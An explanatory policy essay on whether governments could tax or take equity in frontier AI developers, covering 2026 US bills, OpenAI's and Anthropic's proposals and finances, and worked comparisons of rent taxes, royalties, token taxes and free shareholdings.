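# Could Governments Take and Keep a Share of Frontier AI Profits?

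## What AI windfall proposals would take, and what counts as lasting

An AI windfall proposal is a plan to give the public a share of the profits or ownership of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. Researchers have discussed the idea since at least 2020. It reached mainstream politics in the United States in 2026, when members of Congress introduced several bills to tax AI companies, and two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, made their own offers.

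Most of the argument starts from jobs, because governments raise much of their money from people's pay. The Congressional Budget Office, Congress's budget forecaster, expects $1.8 trillion from US payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026). If AI takes over paid work, more income goes to company owners, and governments lose revenue just as more people need help. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on the economic effects of AI, puts the worst case for developed countries at a 15% fall in tax revenue. That scenario is disputed. The Congressional Research Service, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), found no evidence of widespread labour-market disruption from AI as of July 2026, and the budget office has left open the possibility that new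 jobs will make up for lost ones.

### Who would pay

AI windfall proposals mainly target frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies spend heavily to train a model and then sell access to it by subscription or by usage.

Anthropic's growth shows why people expect large profits. Its annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Fortune (2026) reported that it had reached $47 billion by May 2026. That spring, investors valued the company at $965 billion, which makes sense only if they expect very large profits for many years.

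Current accounts are harder to read. In the October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The loss is probably not a cause for alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it to an accounting effect, because Anthropic had to revalue notes that investors were going to convert into shares as its share price rose. Mowshowitz considers the business profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

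The whole industry is spending on that scale. The Congressional Research Service cites a projection of more than $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, and one investment manager's estimate of about $7.5 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Investors expect to earn this money back with a return. The same survey also describes the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, when investors put too much money into technologies that did change the world, and then lost much of it. So the large profits are still mostly a forecast, and even if they arrive, part of them will only repay what investors put in.

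### Rent and quasi-rent

Economic rent is income above what was needed to bring about an investment, including a normal return for its risk. A government could take this part without discouraging investment. The term does not mean rent paid to a landlord, although the idea began with land.

Suppose it costs $40 a barrel to find oil, drill the wells and pump it, including the return investors could have earned on another venture of the same risk. If the oil sells for $70, the remaining $30 is rent. A government could take $25 of it and the company would still have gone ahead, because it keeps $5 more than it needed.

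A quasi-rent is a surplus that looks like rent once investors have spent their money, but they would not have spent it without the prospect of that surplus. A drug patent is the standard example. Suppose a company spends $100 million on each of ten possible drugs, $1 billion in all, and only one works. Each pill costs $1 to make and sells for $11, and the company sells 140 million of them before the patent runs out, which leaves $1.4 billion above the cost of manufacture. If investors, knowing the odds and the wait, would not have put in their $1 billion for less than $1.4 billion back, there is no rent, and the whole $1.4 billion is quasi-rent.

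A government can take a quasi-rent and see no harm for years. If it forced the price down to $2 after the drug reached the market, the factory would keep running, since every pill would still bring in more than it cost to make. But nobody would pay to develop the next ten drugs. An AI model also costs a great deal before the first sale and comparatively little for each use afterwards, so the distinction matters for every scheme below.

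The type of charge also affects whether a project goes ahead. A royalty is a charge on output or revenue, due whether or not the producer makes a profit. A 10% royalty on $70 oil is $7 a barrel. The field above would still be comfortably profitable after paying it. A neighbouring field that costs $66 a barrel earns a rent of only $4, so the royalty would make it unprofitable, the oil would stay in the ground and the government would collect nothing. Governments still use royalties because they are simple to administer. A tax inspector has to count barrels and look up a price, and can ignore the company's claims about its costs.

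### The live proposals

A tax on tokens, the small units of text or data that a model processes, is in effect a royalty on AI. Developers commonly charge by the token. Several proposals would pay into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund often built from oil or mineral income. The main proposals fall into five groups by instrument.

Taxes on tokens or revenue:

- The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a House bill led by Greg Casar, would charge large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever yields more, at starting rates of 2% and 3% according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
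- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% federal levy on revenue from the use of models.
- Tom Steyer, while a candidate for governor of California, proposed a fraction of a cent on each unit of data that large AI companies process, to go into a sovereign wealth fund.
- Senator Ron Wyden's draft plan includes a tax on the gross receipts of US data centre operators, as Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes.

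A tax paid in shares:

- The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Bernie Sanders's bill, would make large AI companies hand half their equity to a federal fund.

Donated shares:

- OpenAI proposed giving the Trump administration a 5% stake, a plan that The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pitched a broader version in 2025, in which AI companies would donate equity to start a public fund that pays citizens directly, according to Quartz.

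A company-run fund:

- Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund inside the company, if stockholders approve, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, reported.

A contractual promise:

- Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI put forward in 2020, a company would bind itself in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large.

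These proposals are at very different stages. The two bills have full legal text, but both will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027. Steyer never specified the "fraction of a cent". Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that AI companies would pay into, but as of May 2026 he had not decided whether the contribution would be a tax.

Some economists would rely on general taxes instead of a special instrument for AI. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg that income and consumption will still exist in an economy full of AI, so governments can keep taxing them. He also doubts that anyone can define a token well enough to tax it. According to Leddy, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a specific AI tax to do much less than its supporters hope, and would rather see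 lawmakers revise capital taxation in general. A broad tax on capital is a serious alternative because it would reach AI profits wherever they arise, including at companies that only use the models. But it would not give the public a claim on AI companies in particular, which is the aim of the windfall proposals.

### Why people compare AI with oil

Governments have most often tried to do this with oil, gas and mining. In these industries, a few companies collect the surplus over cost, which can be enormous and depends partly on luck. Governments have taxed that surplus in different ways for decades, so there is a record of the results. These industries also provided most of the money for the sovereign wealth funds that campaigners point to. The Sanders bill cites the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state set up with oil revenue about fifty years ago and which pays residents a yearly dividend.

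The comparison is useful but breaks down in two places. First, ore and oil deposits cannot move. A company that dislikes Norway's taxes can stop investing there, but the oil stays under the Norwegian sea bed, and whoever extracts it will owe tax in Norway. A trained model is a set of files. Its developer can copy them to servers in another country, sell access over the internet, and place legal ownership with a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Data centres, staff and customers are harder to move, but Leddy quotes both the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute's Scott Lincicome warning that tighter American treatment of data centres could send construction overseas.

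The other difference is that in most countries the government owns the oil and minerals below ground, whereas no government owns Claude or ChatGPT. A company needs a licence to extract those resources, so a royalty is closer to a price than to a tax, and a government that doesn't like the offer can keep its oil. The analyst Tad DeHaven makes this argument against the Sanders bill in Thomson Reuters' coverage, noting that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds rest on resources their governments already owned or controlled.

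Supporters of the bill answer, in much of its opening text, that AI is itself a public resource because its value derives from books, art, journalism, code and conversations that the public produced over generations. This has some force as a moral claim, but as a legal claim it is much weaker than a title to the sea bed, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality. When the US government has recently become a shareholder in private firms, it has often put in money. Quartz mentions Intel, and nine quantum computing firms under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises the semiconductor industry. Frontier AI developers have raised their money from private investors, so a government that wants shares in them has less to offer in return.

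### A test of durability

A windfall scheme is durable if, ten years and one change of government later, it is still in force, still collects roughly what its sponsors promised, and still pays the intended people. Four questions settle it:

1. Is the scheme still in force?
2. Does it still collect what its sponsors promised?
3. Has the taxed activity stayed within the government's reach?
4. Does the money reach the people the scheme named?

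A tax is in force if no later legislature has repealed or suspended it, and a company's own promise is in force if it still binds the company under new shareholders and managers.

Because AI profits may never appear, it is fairer to judge a proposal by the share of actual profits or revenue it collects, compared with the share its sponsors announced, than by the total it raises. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the Casar bill, says in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. That should not count as a failure. Where sponsors do give a sum, it is worth keeping so that later observers can check it. Representative Andrea Salinas, for instance, projects that a one-cent tax on each kilowatt-hour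 used by larger data centres would raise $1.76 billion a year.

The question about reach gives early warning, because revenue can hold up for years while the activity that produces it shifts elsewhere. Profits may move to a foreign subsidiary. Customers may move to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, leaving the developer with no sale to tax. Casar's office has considered the open-weight case, and the bill would tax a company that runs such a model to cut its workforce costs.

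A scheme can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a government holds 5% of a developer, and the company then doubles its number of shares by issuing new ones to staff and investors. The law hasn't been repealed and the government still has all its shares, but its claim on future profits has fallen to 2.5%. The Sanders bill guards against this dilution by applying the tax again to newly issued shares. A tax may also raise as much as its sponsors forecast, while a later legislature spends the money on something else. The Sanders bill would leave considerable room for that because it directs payments to the public and spending on needs such as health care and housing "in such manner as Congress may provide".

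Whether Alaska's oil dividend counts as lasting depends on whether the test is that payments continue or that the amount stays steady. The state's oil fund has paid residents a dividend every year recently, but the amount has varied widely. According to the figures in the Sanders bill, it was $3,284 a person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A family that had planned around the 2022 payment would have received less than it expected in each of the next three years.

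## Whether frontier AI developers earn a rent that can be taxed

On their latest figures, OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet earn a clear economic rent. OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic is close to break-even, while the companies that make AI chips have earned far more. This could change quickly, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. So it also matters how a government would recognise a developer's rent if one appeared.

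### The latest accounts

OpenAI's figures come from investor documents that journalists have seen. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, and that the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, and "adjusted" usually means that the company has left out items such as pay in shares. The loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, but grew in dollars.

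Anthropic's figures are firmer, because it has to publish accounts before it can sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. In the table below, the second-quarter computing cost comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The approximate figures are based on growth rates from the filing, as reported in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026).

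| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Computing costs | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | $4.7bn | about $3.4bn | about $1.40 | −$1.7bn |
| April–June | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | +$1.0bn |
| July–September | $17.0bn | about $9.9bn | about $1.70 | −$0.6bn |

The April–June quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). In the filing, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company blamed its return to a loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Its own adjusted margin,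 which also leaves out pay in shares, was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Anthropic's margin for the same three months was −3%, 8% or 15%, depending on which costs one counts. Pay in shares should count as a cost when measuring rent, because engineers who receive shares would otherwise want cash, and the shares dilute other shareholders' claims. Whether the donation charge should count is more debatable.

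Anthropic also earned $2.4 billion in interest over the first nine months of the year, more than its $1.3 billion operating loss. The interest is an ordinary return on money in the bank. A tax on total profit would collect some of it, but that revenue would not show whether selling AI produces a surplus.

The two companies' revenues are hard to compare because Anthropic includes its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20. One method gives revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, and the other gives revenue of $80. The profit is the same, but a company using the first method would pay more under a percentage levy on revenue.

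### A profitable model and an unprofitable company

A developer can profit from every model it sells and still lose money overall, because it is always paying to train the next one.

A developer can report a loss even when its current model was a good investment, because it is already spending on the next one. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model. The next year, customers pay $4 billion for access and the servers cost $2 billion, so the model has returned twice its training cost. If the developer also spends $5 billion that year training a successor, it reports a loss of $3 billion.

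If the developer could stop there and keep its customers, the $2 billion a year would soon become rent. But if customers would leave for a better model within months, the developer must build a successor to stay in business, and it earns no rent until revenue covers that cost too. Anthropic's account supports the second case. Mowshowitz takes the core business plan in its filing to be "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic's revenue growth also fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'.

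Reported profit will also become harder to interpret. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now also leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and spreads the cost over time. Its profit in a given year could therefore rise or fall even if its sales and payments stay the same.

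### Where one dollar goes

A law firm that uses an AI drafting tool often buys it from an application company, which buys tokens from a model developer. The application company keeps part of the law firm's money and passes on the rest. Suppose it passes one dollar to Anthropic.

On the third-quarter figures, Anthropic spent about $1.03 against that dollar: 58 cents on computing, 12 cents on the donation charge and 33 cents on everything else, including staff.

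Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money from Anthropic in two ways. They sell it computing power, and they take a share of sales through their online marketplaces, which bring in more than 40% of its revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them. OpenAI has depended even more on a single supplier. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

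Much of the money then goes to hardware makers. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. If the same split applied to Anthropic's 58 cents, about 46 cents would go on equipment. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, reported an operating profit of $36 billion on $57 billion of revenue in the quarter to October 2025, a margin of 63%. At that margin, equipment makers would keep 29 cents of the original dollar as profit, while Anthropic kept none. The 29 cents is an upper limit because the cloud company takes its own profit first, some of the money pays for electricity, and some equipment is less profitable than Nvidia's chips.

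AI chips also need fast memory, which comes largely from two South Korean companies. For July–September 2025, SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 47%. Samsung's chip division, which also makes many other kinds of chip, had a margin of about 21%.

These margins look more like rent than anything in the developers' accounts, but part of them may be quasi-rent. Memory makers build factories years before they know what demand will be, and SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023. Investors who stayed through that year expected profits in better years to make up for the loss.

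A windfall scheme that targets only developers would therefore miss much of the present surplus, some of which belongs to companies outside the United States. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect this pattern to strengthen over the longer run. In their model, production needs both thinking and physical equipment, and neither can fully replace the other. If AI can do all the thinking and keeps getting more abundant, equipment becomes the bottleneck, and the share of income going to the owners of computers and robots rises towards 100%. They therefore favour policies that spread the ownership of capital in general, or the income from it, rather than a charge on AI services alone. The result depends on the assumption that neither input can fully replace the other, which is plausible for factories and less certain for software.

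### Reasons to expect a developer rent

Growiec and colleagues also give the main reason to expect a rent. Few companies can pay to train a frontier model, but one that has can copy it onto as many servers as it can find, so the market tends towards a few large sellers. They suspect that developers are deliberately charging low prices for now to grow. If so, today's losses are partly an investment in a future monopoly.

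Data could add to the advantage. A developer with many customers may learn more about where its models fail, and can use that knowledge in training if its contracts allow. The figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published do not include a value for this.

AI that speeds up AI research would matter more. Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If a company's models help it build the next ones faster than rivals can, its lead could sustain itself, and it would earn more than it needed to justify the original investment. But if every leading developer gets the same speed-up, they will just compete faster.

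Computing power is scarce at present, which helps some developers and hurts others. Anthropic says that its short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Under the older contracts, it pays prices set before the increase but sells its services at today's prices, and the difference is a rent. Under the short-term contracts, the supplier collects that difference instead. Either way, the gain lasts only until the contracts run out or new data centres end the shortage.

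Investors clearly expect Anthropic to earn far more than a normal return. By October, they had put $141 billion into the company, which still held $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. MarketWatch reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If investors expected only a normal return, they would pay roughly what the business had cost to build. The gap of more than $1.3 trillion between the valuation and the money invested is, in effect, their forecast of profits above that return.

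There are two reasons not to treat this gap as taxable rent. First, part of it compensates investors for the risk of backing a loser, as with the drug company whose one success pays for nine failures. To see what is left, someone would have to subtract the money investors lose on other AI companies. Second, the forecast may be wrong. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, estimated that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if its AI spending passed $600 billion before 2031 and revenue did not keep up.

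### Reasons to expect a quasi-rent, or none

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It owes $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027. Four quarters at its latest level of revenue would bring in $67.8 billion, so Anthropic has to keep growing just to cover these payments, before it pays any staff.

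By Tully's count, Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in its seven main contracts, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic with an airline that leases aircraft 12 to 18 months ahead and then has to fill the seats.

This makes the developer's position like the drug company's. If a government taxed the developer's sales heavily in 2028, it would keep its servers running but would reconsider signing the next round of contracts.

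Competition is already pushing prices down. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. OpenAI's recovery came partly from what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts. Its revenue has also been hard to predict. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

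However, existing customers are buying far more than before. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. The actual figure in September was about 900%, meaning those customers were spending nine times as much. This is good evidence of demand but weak evidence of a lasting rent, because customers who increase their spending that quickly could move it elsewhere just as quickly. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers also account for about a quarter of its revenue for the nine months, which gives them room to bargain.

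Open-weight models, including capable ones from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, limit what any developer can charge. Suppose a task costs $1 in computing with either a downloaded model or the best closed one, and the closed model's better answer is worth an extra $3 to the customer. The closed developer can charge up to $4. If a new open-weight release narrows the difference to 50 cents, the developer can charge at most $1.50, and its margin falls from $3 to 50 cents even though its own model is as good as before.

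In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60. Customers still pay more for the best closed models. One reason is that a mistake in a long piece of software can cost much more than the tokens. But a developer has to keep training models to stay ahead, and profit that depends on continued spending is closer to quasi-rent than to rent.

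The evidence against a lasting rent is currently stronger than the evidence for one. Anthropic and OpenAI are cutting prices to win customers from each other, and neither has stayed profitable for a full year. The case for a rent rests mostly on what may happen if fewer serious competitors remain or one developer gets far ahead of the rest.

### How the best tax depends on competition

The number of competitors also affects what a government should tax. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, published a model of this in July. It has three kinds of worker:

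- Substitutable workers, such as routine coders and customer-service staff, do work that AI can also do, and their wages fall as AI improves.
- Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, help build AI, and their wages rise faster than the economy.
- Other workers, such as doctors and teachers, use AI without competing with it, and their wages grow in line with the economy.

If many companies compete to sell AI, its price falls to the cost of producing it, leaving no monopoly profit to tax. A tax on AI output would also slow the use of a valuable technology. In the model, the government does better to tax engineers and other workers who complement AI, since they gain most, and pay the workers who lose. If the government only wants to restore the losers' old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because a smaller share of a larger economy is enough.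 If it wants everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

A monopolist would charge more for AI and sell less of it. This would slow the spread of AI, so wages would diverge less, but the economy would also grow less and there would be less to share. A government could restore the competitive outcome by capping the price at the competitive level or taxing away the whole monopoly profit. Jackson and Kanik focus mainly on the case where politics allows only a partial tax on profits.

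They find that a profit tax alone raises too little in the early years. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 1,000 workers each earn $100 a day, and a monopolist finds a way to do a day of their work for $90. It charges $95 and sells 150 days of work, for a daily profit of $750. Employers can now get the work done for $95, so all 1,000 workers have to accept that wage, including those whom AI has not replaced. Together they lose $5,000 a day, and even a 100% profit tax would cover only 15% of that loss.

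Later the cost falls to $20. The monopolist charges $60, sells 1,200 days of work and makes $48,000. The workers are $40,000 a day worse off than at the start, and a profit tax could cover the whole loss. Until profits are that large, a government that wants to compensate them fully also has to tax the complementary workers.

The model probably makes the early years look easier than they would be. It assumes that labour alone produces AI, with no chips to buy and no training costs to recover. A real developer's profits would come later, and a chipmaker might take some of them. The market in late 2026 looks more like the model's competitive case, so a tax on developers' profits would probably raise little for now.

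### Figures that would reveal a lasting rent

One profitable quarter would not be enough evidence of a rent, as Anthropic's return to a loss showed. Five kinds of evidence would be more convincing, especially if they held for several years.

Suppose investors have put $100 billion into a developer and need a return of 12% a year to accept the risk. The first $12 billion of annual profit, after all costs including training and pay in shares, is their normal return. Only profit above that could be rent, and only once it had made up for earlier losses. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, or $10 billion a year at that pace, before subtracting the cost of pay in shares.

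If a developer's cost per token fell but its price for the same quality of work did not, it would have market power. Anthropic does not publish how many tokens it processes, or its revenue and cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require these figures and set a common definition of a token. The SEC already requires oil and gas companies to report their production, average price received and average production cost. With the same data for AI, a tax designer could estimate the surplus per token much as one estimates the surplus per barrel of oil.

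If a developer can still charge much more than the cost of running an open-weight model of similar quality a year or more after that model's release, it has an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. That advantage might be its reputation, its data or how deeply customers have built its products into their work.

**Training costs as a share of revenue.** If a developer spends a smaller share of its revenue on training new models and its customers stay, it no longer needs all that spending to keep them. If they leave, it needed its earlier profits to keep up with competitors.

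**Margins along the supply chain.** If the surplus were moving towards the developers that windfall proposals target, chipmakers' margins would fall and developers' margins would rise. If both fell, customers would be getting the gains through lower prices, and a government would have to tax the profits of businesses that use AI and the wages they pay.

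## Choosing between a profit tax, a revenue tax and a shareholding

A tax on profit above a normal return, a tax on revenue and a free shareholding can raise similar sums from a successful AI company, but they have very different effects on a company that fails and on investors who don't yet know whether a company will succeed. The simplest way to compare them is to apply each to the same imaginary company.

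### The example

The lab spends $100 billion in year 0 to train a model, then sells access to it for three years, until it becomes obsolete. Investors could earn 10% a year on other equally risky ventures, so 10% is the normal return.

| $ billion | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 100 | – | – | – |
| Revenue | – | 80 | 130 | 170 |
| Running costs | – | 50 | 70 | 90 |
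| Cash surplus | −100 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Surplus in today's money | −100 | 27.3 | 49.6 | 60.1 |

The last row allows for the delay. The $30 billion that arrives in year 1 is worth $27.3 billion today, because $27.3 billion invested at 10% would grow to $30 billion by then. The general formula is:

Rent = the sum, over all years t, of (R − C − I) ÷ (1 + r)^t

R is revenue, C is running costs, I is investment and r is the normal return. The three surpluses are worth $137 billion today, so subtracting the $100 billion investment leaves a rent of about $37 billion.

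Suppose the model sells badly. Revenue is $70 billion, $105 billion and $135 billion, and running costs stay the same. The surpluses are $20 billion, $35 billion and $45 billion, so investors get back the $100 billion they put in, with no return for waiting or taking risk. In today's money they lose $19.1 billion.

All the sums below are in today's money unless they come with a year, and they leave out the corporate income tax.

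### A cash-flow tax

In 1948 the American economist E. Cary Brown analysed a tax that makes the government a silent partner in every investment. Each year it takes a fixed share, T, of revenue minus all spending:

Tax in a year = T × (R − C − I)

When the result is negative, the government pays the company. At a 40% rate, it would pay the lab $40 billion in year 0 and then collect $12 billion, $24 billion and $32 billion. Its gain is worth $14.8 billion, or 40% of the rent. Investors put up 60% of the money and keep 60% of the surpluses, so the tax doesn't change their rate of return or stop a worthwhile lab from being worth building.

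If the model fails, the government gets its $40 billion back over three years without interest, and loses $7.6 billion. This is fair, but it requires the government to send $40 billion of public money to an AI company before the company has sold anything, which few governments would do.

### A resource rent tax

Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross, two economists who were studying how poorer countries could tax foreign mining companies, proposed a way round the payment in 1975. The government contributes nothing at the start. Instead, the company carries its unrecovered costs forward, and they grow each year at an uplift rate, u. It pays tax only once it has recovered them all:

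Balance = last year's unrecovered balance × (1 + u) + R − C − I

Tax = T × balance, if the balance is positive

After a year in which the company pays tax, the balance starts again from zero. Here is the successful lab with a 40% tax and a 10% uplift rate:

| $ billion | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrecovered balance after uplift | – | −110 | −88 | −30.8 |
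| Cash surplus | −100 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| New balance | −100 | −80 | −28 | 49.2 |
| Tax at 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.7 |

The $19.7 billion in year 3 is worth $14.8 billion today, the same amount the cash-flow tax collects. The amounts are equal because the uplift works like interest on the $40 billion that the government did not contribute. Australia has used versions of this tax on petroleum and mining.

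If the model fails, the balance at the end is still −$25.4 billion. The lab owes nothing, but it gets no refund either.

The government could wait much longer for revenue from a real developer. If the successful lab spends $80 billion in year 3 on training its next model, it uses up that year's surplus, the balance stays at −$30.8 billion, and the government collects nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI are in roughly this position now. A rent tax on them might collect nothing for years and still be working as designed, but its sponsors would struggle to explain that to voters.

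### Setting the uplift rate

At an uplift rate of 15%, the successful lab's balance in year 3 is $36.6 billion instead of $49.2 billion. The tax falls to $14.6 billion, worth $11.0 billion today. The statutory rate would still be 40%, but the government would get only 30% of the rent. At an uplift rate of 5%, it would get 49%.

The right uplift depends on the return investors need, which nobody can observe directly. If they need 15% to back a project as risky as a frontier model, the successful lab's rent is only $24 billion, and a tax with a 10% uplift takes more than half of it. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to argue that their business is very risky, and a legislature could halve the tax by raising the uplift, without changing the headline rate.

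### A royalty or token tax

A royalty is simpler:

Royalty = q × R

Here q is the royalty rate. A token tax replaces revenue with the number of tokens multiplied by a price or a fixed charge. A 5% royalty on the successful lab collects $4 billion, then $6.5 billion, then $8.5 billion, with a combined present value of $15.4 billion. That is slightly more than the 40% rent tax raises, and the first payment comes two years earlier.

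The failed lab still pays a royalty of $12.6 billion, which increases its loss from $19.1 billion to $31.7 billion. Even for a lab that would succeed, a royalty of about 12% takes the entire $37 billion rent, and investors who expected a higher rate would not build the lab.

This assumes that the lab cannot raise its prices. If every developer pays the royalty and customers have no good untaxed alternative, developers will pass some of the cost on to customers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, see token taxes as a way to tax final consumption, which they distinguish from taxing AI that businesses use as productive capital. On that view, a token tax could sensibly replace lost payroll tax, but it is not a way to take the developers' rent.

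### Free shares

A government that owns a share s of the company without having paid for it receives:

Income = s × dividends

If the successful lab pays out all its surpluses, a free 5% stake brings in $1.5 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion, with a present value of $6.8 billion. The same stake in the failed lab is worth $4.0 billion.

A 5% stake takes 18.5% of the rent, because the government gets a share of the surpluses without contributing to the $100 billion investment that produced them. A 27% stake would take all of it. If the company reinvests everything instead of paying dividends, as fast-growing companies often do, the government has to sell shares to get any cash.

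### What investors expect beforehand

Investors have to commit the $100 billion before they know whether the lab will succeed. Suppose they think success and failure are equally likely. Without any charge, they expect to gain $8.9 billion, the average of a $37.0 billion gain and a $19.1 billion loss.

| $ billion in today's money | Collected if the lab succeeds | Collected if it fails | Investors' expected gain |
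| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No charge | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 40% cash-flow tax | 14.8 | −7.6 | 5.4 |
| 40% rent tax, 10% uplift | 14.8 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 40% rent tax, 15% uplift | 11.0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 5% royalty | 15.4 | 12.6 | −5.1 |
| 5% free shares | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Investors would not build the lab under a 5% royalty. The rent tax with a 10% uplift also does worse than its reputation suggests. It takes $14.8 billion from a winner and refunds nothing to a loser, which amounts to 83% of the expected rent. This is a good argument for a higher uplift rate. At 20%, the tax takes about 38% of the expected rent, close to the cash-flow tax's 40%. A company with other profits, such as Google, would need the higher rate less if the law let it deduct the cost of a failed model from those profits.

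The royalty looks so bad partly because its 5% rate is high. A royalty of about 2.6% would leave investors with the same $1.5 billion as the rent tax with a 10% uplift. But even at that rate, the royalty would change how the lab runs its business. If a task costs 98 cents to serve and sells for $1, a 3% royalty turns a profit of 2 cents into a loss of 1 cent, and the lab stops offering it. Under a rent tax, the sale would still be profitable, so the lab would keep offering the task.

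### H.R. 10044, a token tax that rises with unemployment

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, H.R. 10044, is the closest of the current bills to a royalty. Each year, a large AI company would pay 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its receipts from AI services, whichever is higher. Those receipts would include certain dealings with related companies.

The token calculation gives the higher tax whenever the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could easily happen with subscriptions. Suppose a customer pays $200 a month and uses tokens that would cost $1,000 if bought individually. Three percent of the revenue is $6, but 2% of the token value is $20, or 10% of what the customer paid. A company with many heavy subscribers could therefore owe well over 3% of its revenue.

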